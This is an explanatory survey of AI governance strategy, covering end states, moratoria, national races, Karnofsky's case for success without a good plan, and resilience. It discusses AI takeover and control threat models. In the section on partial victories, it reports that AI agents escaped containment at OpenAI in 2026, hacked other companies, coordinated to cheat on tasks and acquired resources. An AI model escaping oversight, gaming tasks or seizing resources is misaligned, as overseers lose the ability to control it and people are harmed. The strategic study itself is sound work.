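On the EA Forum, a reader pointed out that Convergence Analysis had left out a scenario in which a few AI powers coexist, either because they get along or because each can destroy the others. A second reader replied that a race toward greater machine intelligence would turn this balance into something else within a few years.

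Katzke and Bullock's doubts about mutually assured destruction might not apply here because, according to a footnote, states with transformative AI might be rational enough for it to work. That would not answer the second reader's objection, since even perfectly rational states may attack when they expect a rival to pull ahead.

MIRI has examined a version in which states prevent this by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that the arrangement is stable only if states can monitor and disrupt rival projects. States can probably do both while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but smaller or better hidden projects could make the arrangement collapse even if no state wanted that. Barnett and Scher look for ways to turn the threat of sabotage into a verified international agreement, so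 they treat the arrangement mainly as a way to gain time.

### Matching the strategy to the situation

In December 2024, Convergence Analysis compared three strategies that correspond closely to its earlier end states. *Cooperative development* uses regulation to keep trustworthy developers in the lead, so that they can build protective AI first. Its supporters include Buterin and the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky. Under *strategic advantage*, the United States or an alliance takes control of AI companies and races to a dominant position. A *global moratorium* stops or slows the most advanced work to gain time. The organization examined how much each strategy depends on how difficult alignment is and how soon AI can replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

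| Strategy | Conditions that favour it | Possible changes of course |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | Easy alignment and a long wait; with enough time, any level of difficulty | Can move to either of the others |
| Strategic advantage | Easy alignment but less than five years left; sometimes moderate difficulty | Hard to leave, because arms races are hard to stop |
| Global moratorium | Very hard alignment, unless the wait is long; an extremely short wait even if alignment is easier | Can move to cooperative development, with a risk of sudden progress if chips have kept improving; a move to strategic advantage looks infeasible |

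These results assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the planner starts out roughly indifferent among them. They therefore show in which direction evidence should shift a planner's preferences, but not which strategy the planner should ultimately choose. In the study's assessment, cooperative development is the easiest to enact and a moratorium the hardest.

A reader raised the more serious problem that planners must choose before they know how hard alignment is. Even a modest chance that it is hard might justify a moratorium, because a misaligned AI would do far more damage than a delay. One of the study's authors agreed that a calculation over the full range of possibilities would probably favour a moratorium more than the study did, but added that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible, because people could lose the chance to build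 defences. The comparison therefore depends on what follows a failed moratorium, as the leviathan test does.

Cooperative development is the better starting strategy given which changes of course are possible later, as long as there is time to make them. The study's shortest timeline had transformative AI arriving about three years after December 2024, and two of those years have passed. By the study's reasoning, anyone who still expects transformative AI by the end of 2027 should already be pressing for a moratorium.

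### Four scenarios and nine visions

Barnett and Scher organise about 400 research questions around four scenarios, and ask what a successful end state would be for each. They rate the scenarios on four kinds of risk:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
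| US National Project: the United States races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage: states hold each other back | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, which partly explains why they favour a halt. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would lower the ratings in the first column, but the national project would still look risky because its ratings for war and lock-in would remain high.

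The question of end states is hard for every scenario. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how the light-touch world could stay stable, and they expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance. A country running a national project has to turn a technical lead into lasting dominance without war, loss of control over AI or a seizure of power at home. Barnett and Scher call even their preferred halt "not a complete strategy", because it lasts only until researchers have good reason to think development can safely resume.

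They also distinguish the Off Switch from the Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development, and the Halt is the decision to use it. People who oppose stopping now could still support building the capacity, for example to deal with terrorism or an unexpected emergency.

Around the start of 2026, IAPS published a wider comparison in which Delaney and colleagues set out nine strategic visions. BlueDot Impact explains in its course that the visions differ in whether companies or governments control AI and in how centralised development is. Delaney and colleagues rate each vision on feasibility and on the risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power, then consider which policies would be desirable under which visions.

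The value of a larger American lead over China in AI depends on the end state a planner wants. A planner who wants the United States to dominate AI needs the lead, but Delaney and colleagues find it less valuable for visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. For planners who want a halt, a larger lead would let the United States pause alone for longer, but would also give it more to surrender in an agreement with China.

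Better cybersecurity at AI developers, by contrast, is desirable under almost every vision, because a thief who copies an advanced model can undermine a moratorium, end a country's lead, or give attackers a tool before defenders are ready. Barnett and Scher's sabotage scenario may be an exception. It requires security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe and disrupt each other's projects.

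## The case for working without an agreed end state

Open Philanthropy began funding AI governance in about 2015 and struggled to find projects worth paying for. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) writes that this was partly because nobody could say which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidates with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus. They even disagreed about whether faster AI progress makes catastrophe more or less likely. There may have been less agreement in 2021 than a few years earlier.

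Muehlhauser advised people to prepare for an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which governments and companies might make the decisions that matter most. Until then, they could develop skills, earn credibility in government or at a leading AI company, and keep thinking about strategy. He warned that several people had already tried to clarify strategy through research, without obvious success.

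The disagreements Muehlhauser lists are mostly about cause and effect. Two people who both want a permanent moratorium can still disagree about whether faster progress now would help, since a frightening advance might win support for a ban or might come before a ban is possible. Supporters of theories of victory can still cite these disagreements as evidence for their view, because people with different end states in mind will naturally disagree about which steps are worth taking, and the value of some goals, such as a larger American lead over China, does depend on the end state. But Muehlhauser also notes that a funder can be clear enough about a goal to spend heavily on it without expert consensus, so agreement may not be what the field most needs.

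The advice to wait holds only for a limited time. Muehlhauser guessed that crunch time, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, now sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Anyone who finds that estimate credible should already be using the influence they have saved up, whether or not the field has agreed on an end state.

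### Succeeding without a good plan

In "Success without dignity" (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that things might go well even if people handled AI badly. The title plays on "Death with dignity", Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase for a doomed humanity that at least puts up a good fight, as Karnofsky explains in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

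Before making his 2023 argument, Karnofsky had written two "success stories", in which a leading AI company and an organisation that monitors safety standards make many good choices. Katzke and Bullock describe such stories as related to theories of victory but distinct from them. Karnofsky's 2023 argument depends on fewer good choices. He supposes that the groups working on misaligned AI hardly grow and make no surprising discoveries, and still puts humanity's chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent.

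In this story, developers first build AI that is roughly as capable as a person and mostly safe. This might be easy. A model that has learned mainly by predicting human text may already understand what its supervisors want, so a little accurate feedback could be enough to make it do what they want. Developers could also train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, and have people audit the arguments. If alignment at this level is easy, safe systems will greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

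Somebody might still build a more powerful and less safe AI system, but by then a huge automated workforce would be available to help prevent it. Karnofsky names several developments that could each change the outcome. Researchers might find a cheap alignment method that also works on far more capable systems. A decisive demonstration of danger might persuade governments to impose strict standards and monitoring. Or AI might become so good at finding and fixing security holes that people could contain even extremely capable systems.

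Only one of these has to happen. If each had an independent one-in-three chance, at least one would happen about 70 per cent of the time. But all of them require safe human-level AI first, and if that has an even chance, the overall probability falls to about 35 per cent. Karnofsky gives no figures for the separate steps, but a story with many doubtful steps can still have reasonable odds in this way.

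Many modest improvements help, because even imperfect measures may prevent a catastrophe. People who think only a miracle can save humanity will concentrate on buying time and finding brilliant researchers. Karnofsky would add better security, workable standards, clear public communication and a good reputation with regulators.

Karnofsky considers three objections:

- AI might pass so quickly from human level to far beyond it that nobody gets to use the safe workforce. Karnofsky thinks this is possible but less likely than not, and that even a few months could allow a lot of work.
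- Human-level ability might bring ambitious, misaligned goals with it, a point Karnofsky has debated with Nate Soares of MIRI. Karnofsky replies that current training methods are not clearly set up to produce such goals.
- A few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. Karnofsky sees little sign in history of so small a force doing so much damage.

Karnofsky rates each objection as less than 50 per cent likely to be right. Even so, if each has a 40 per cent chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is only about 22 per cent. That is consistent with a better than 10 per cent chance of success, but it is also a good reason not to rely on luck.

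### Whether partial victories count

By July 2025 Karnofsky had become more hopeful about the outcome and less impressed with how people were handling AI. Karnofsky rated humanity's performance close to 0 on a scale of 0 to 10, yet put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people stayed reckless. Opponents had defeated even moderate attempts at regulation. But researchers had had two and a half years to study systems capable enough to show early versions of the dangers but too weak to take over. Companies were also training those systems mostly on short tasks, which give little practice in accumulating power. Karnofsky, who by then worked at the AI company Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, told listeners to take that financial interest into account.

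Some of the hopeful evidence has since weakened. Karnofsky said in the interview that nobody had seen AI models on the loose trying to get money or to set up copies that people could not shut down. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. A clear warning like this is one of the things that could prevent disaster in Karnofsky's story, but it also makes human-level AI look less docile than Karnofsky assumes there. Christiano, whose conversations with Karnofsky helped shape the 2023 argument, told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out a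 solution in time.

Pessimists such as Yudkowsky also doubt that small improvements matter. As Karnofsky understands their view, the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which stays almost flat until people have done enough and then rises steeply. The benefit of a little extra effort is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the present chance of success. Extra effort at a 50 per cent chance achieves about 25 times as much as at 1 per cent, but less than three times as much as at 10 per cent. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore holds even on the pessimists' curve, unless humanity is near the bottom of it. Where humanity stands depends largely on whether an AI system can be somewhat misaligned, as most people are, without trying to take over the world.

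Some problems do have a threshold. Karnofsky argues for more work against sabotage using the example of ten companies with similarly capable models. If only three of them make theft impossible, a hostile state can steal from the other seven, and the world is hardly safer. But if three make sabotage impossible, so that nobody can plant a hidden loyalty in their models, the world has three reliable sources of AI where it might have had none.

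Karnofsky's model for modest progress is the campaign for cage-free eggs. Animal advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies for pledges, and the companies have kept perhaps half of them or more. Karnofsky wants people to find similarly cheap measures for AI companies, accepting that the aim is to improve the situation, not to make it good. But he says the risk cannot become really low unless government policy plays an important role. Since any risk that lasts eventually materializes, modest improvements have to lead to something larger.

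Karnofsky has wondered about a possible end state in which the world gets through the arrival of powerful AI without big changes in the balance of power. Countries might agree on this more easily than on victory for one side.

### Many bets at once

An essay posted on LessWrong in 2026 is more sceptical that anyone can tell which work helps. It compares shaping history to poker, in which a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5 per cent of the money wagered and luck outweighs skill for roughly the first hundred thousand hands, whereas humanity plays only one hand with AI. Interim results may also mislead. In the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's analysts tracked casualties and sortie rates, and their figures improved while the United States lost. The essay concludes that people cannot know when to change strategy or what to change to, and that the field should therefore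 hold a varied portfolio, including ideas that look unpromising, and stay with it for years as a venture fund does.

A simpler argument for variety is that the value of an approach can depend on future events. Methods for verifying a pause treaty, for example, would be vital if the United States and China wanted one but useless if they were at war, and nobody can rule out either possibility.

The poker argument goes too far, however. If feedback is too poor to rank strategies, it is also too poor to show which odd ideas deserve money. Feedback is better for smaller questions. Researchers can train a model to deceive them and check whether their test detects the deception, even though they cannot measure how the test affects humanity's prospects.

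A worse problem with the venture capital comparison is that one AI strategy can undo another, for example when tighter control of AI also concentrates power, whereas a fund loses only its stake when a company fails. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that whatever someone tries to do in AI, some coalition is trying to do the opposite, and that a given project may be barely more likely to help than to harm.

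Karnofsky expects better odds from expanding every kind of safety work at once, because the errors of many separate projects partly average out. But averaging doesn't help when projects deliberately oppose each other. If half the money funds work towards central control and half funds work against it, the net effect could be close to zero however much donors spend. A good portfolio would favour work that helps under many end states, such as security at AI developers, and leave out projects that block each other. Funders can choose such a portfolio without agreeing on one end state, but they need to know which end states each project is meant to support.

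### Resilience in place of a destination

Another approach is to strengthen society against whatever AI brings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and rejected the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

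Kapoor and colleagues criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and industry critics who share that expectation and so focus on slowing AI down. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient, and think too few people are working on such questions.

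They propose a broad set of defences against AI risk, of which alignment is only one part and resilience is the most neglected. Because they expect highly capable models to be widely available, they do not want safety to depend on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands. This approach does not require an agreed end state, because institutions that can adapt are useful in almost any future.

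The approach depends on having enough time and on societies being able to recover from any disasters. If Christiano's one-in-three possibility came true, reforms that take years would arrive too late. Resilience also does not help if a catastrophe kills everyone. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that change will be so sudden, and are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first trials, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Newer models could change that result, and the researchers plan to repeat the trials regularly.

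### The plan of 2024

The April 2026 retrospective *Have we already lost?* offers a case of people working hard on a strategy with only a vague end state. The mid-2024 plan that it reviews had three stages:

1. Buy time, mainly by having companies promise to stop development if tests revealed dangerous capabilities. A less attractive alternative was to win the race by enough to have many months to spare.
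2. Build AI that could double or triple research productivity, and control it with improvised methods that did not have to work on anything much stronger.
3. Turn the AI's work into technical and policy solutions that would make superintelligence go well.

People put the least effort into the third stage, and many hoped to improvise it. The plan therefore had a detailed beginning but no account of what would keep the world safe once superintelligence existed.

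Several expectations behind the plan proved wrong. Other companies adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, and Anthropic later loosened its own. AI progress was fast enough that the author could not rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which left less time than the plan needed. The more ambitious technical research had not produced major results. The US administration openly opposed "AI safety", and Anthropic had hired so much of the field's talent that, in the author's view, the field barely existed outside the company. Commenters disputed this last point. One called it false for governance, policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work.

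*Have we already lost?* nonetheless answers its own question with "no". It notes that Anthropic had stayed competitive with less computing power than its rivals, and that improvised alignment methods had lasted longer than some people expected. The author had seen no sign of AI systems pursuing coherent goals of their own or deliberately sabotaging a company's work, though the break-outs at OpenAI began the following month.

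One commenter said this had been the plan of Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had put much of its work into keeping other plans possible. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a field agrees on a plan, let alone on an end state.

It is also weak evidence about stating plans in general. Katzke and Bullock could point to the neglected third stage, but the plan went wrong earlier, when companies weakened their promises. A clear end state would not have made those promises binding. The author also described the plan two years later, knowing how much of it had failed, and other people involved in 2024 might have described it differently. Nobody can test whether a better-defined goal would have helped during those two years.
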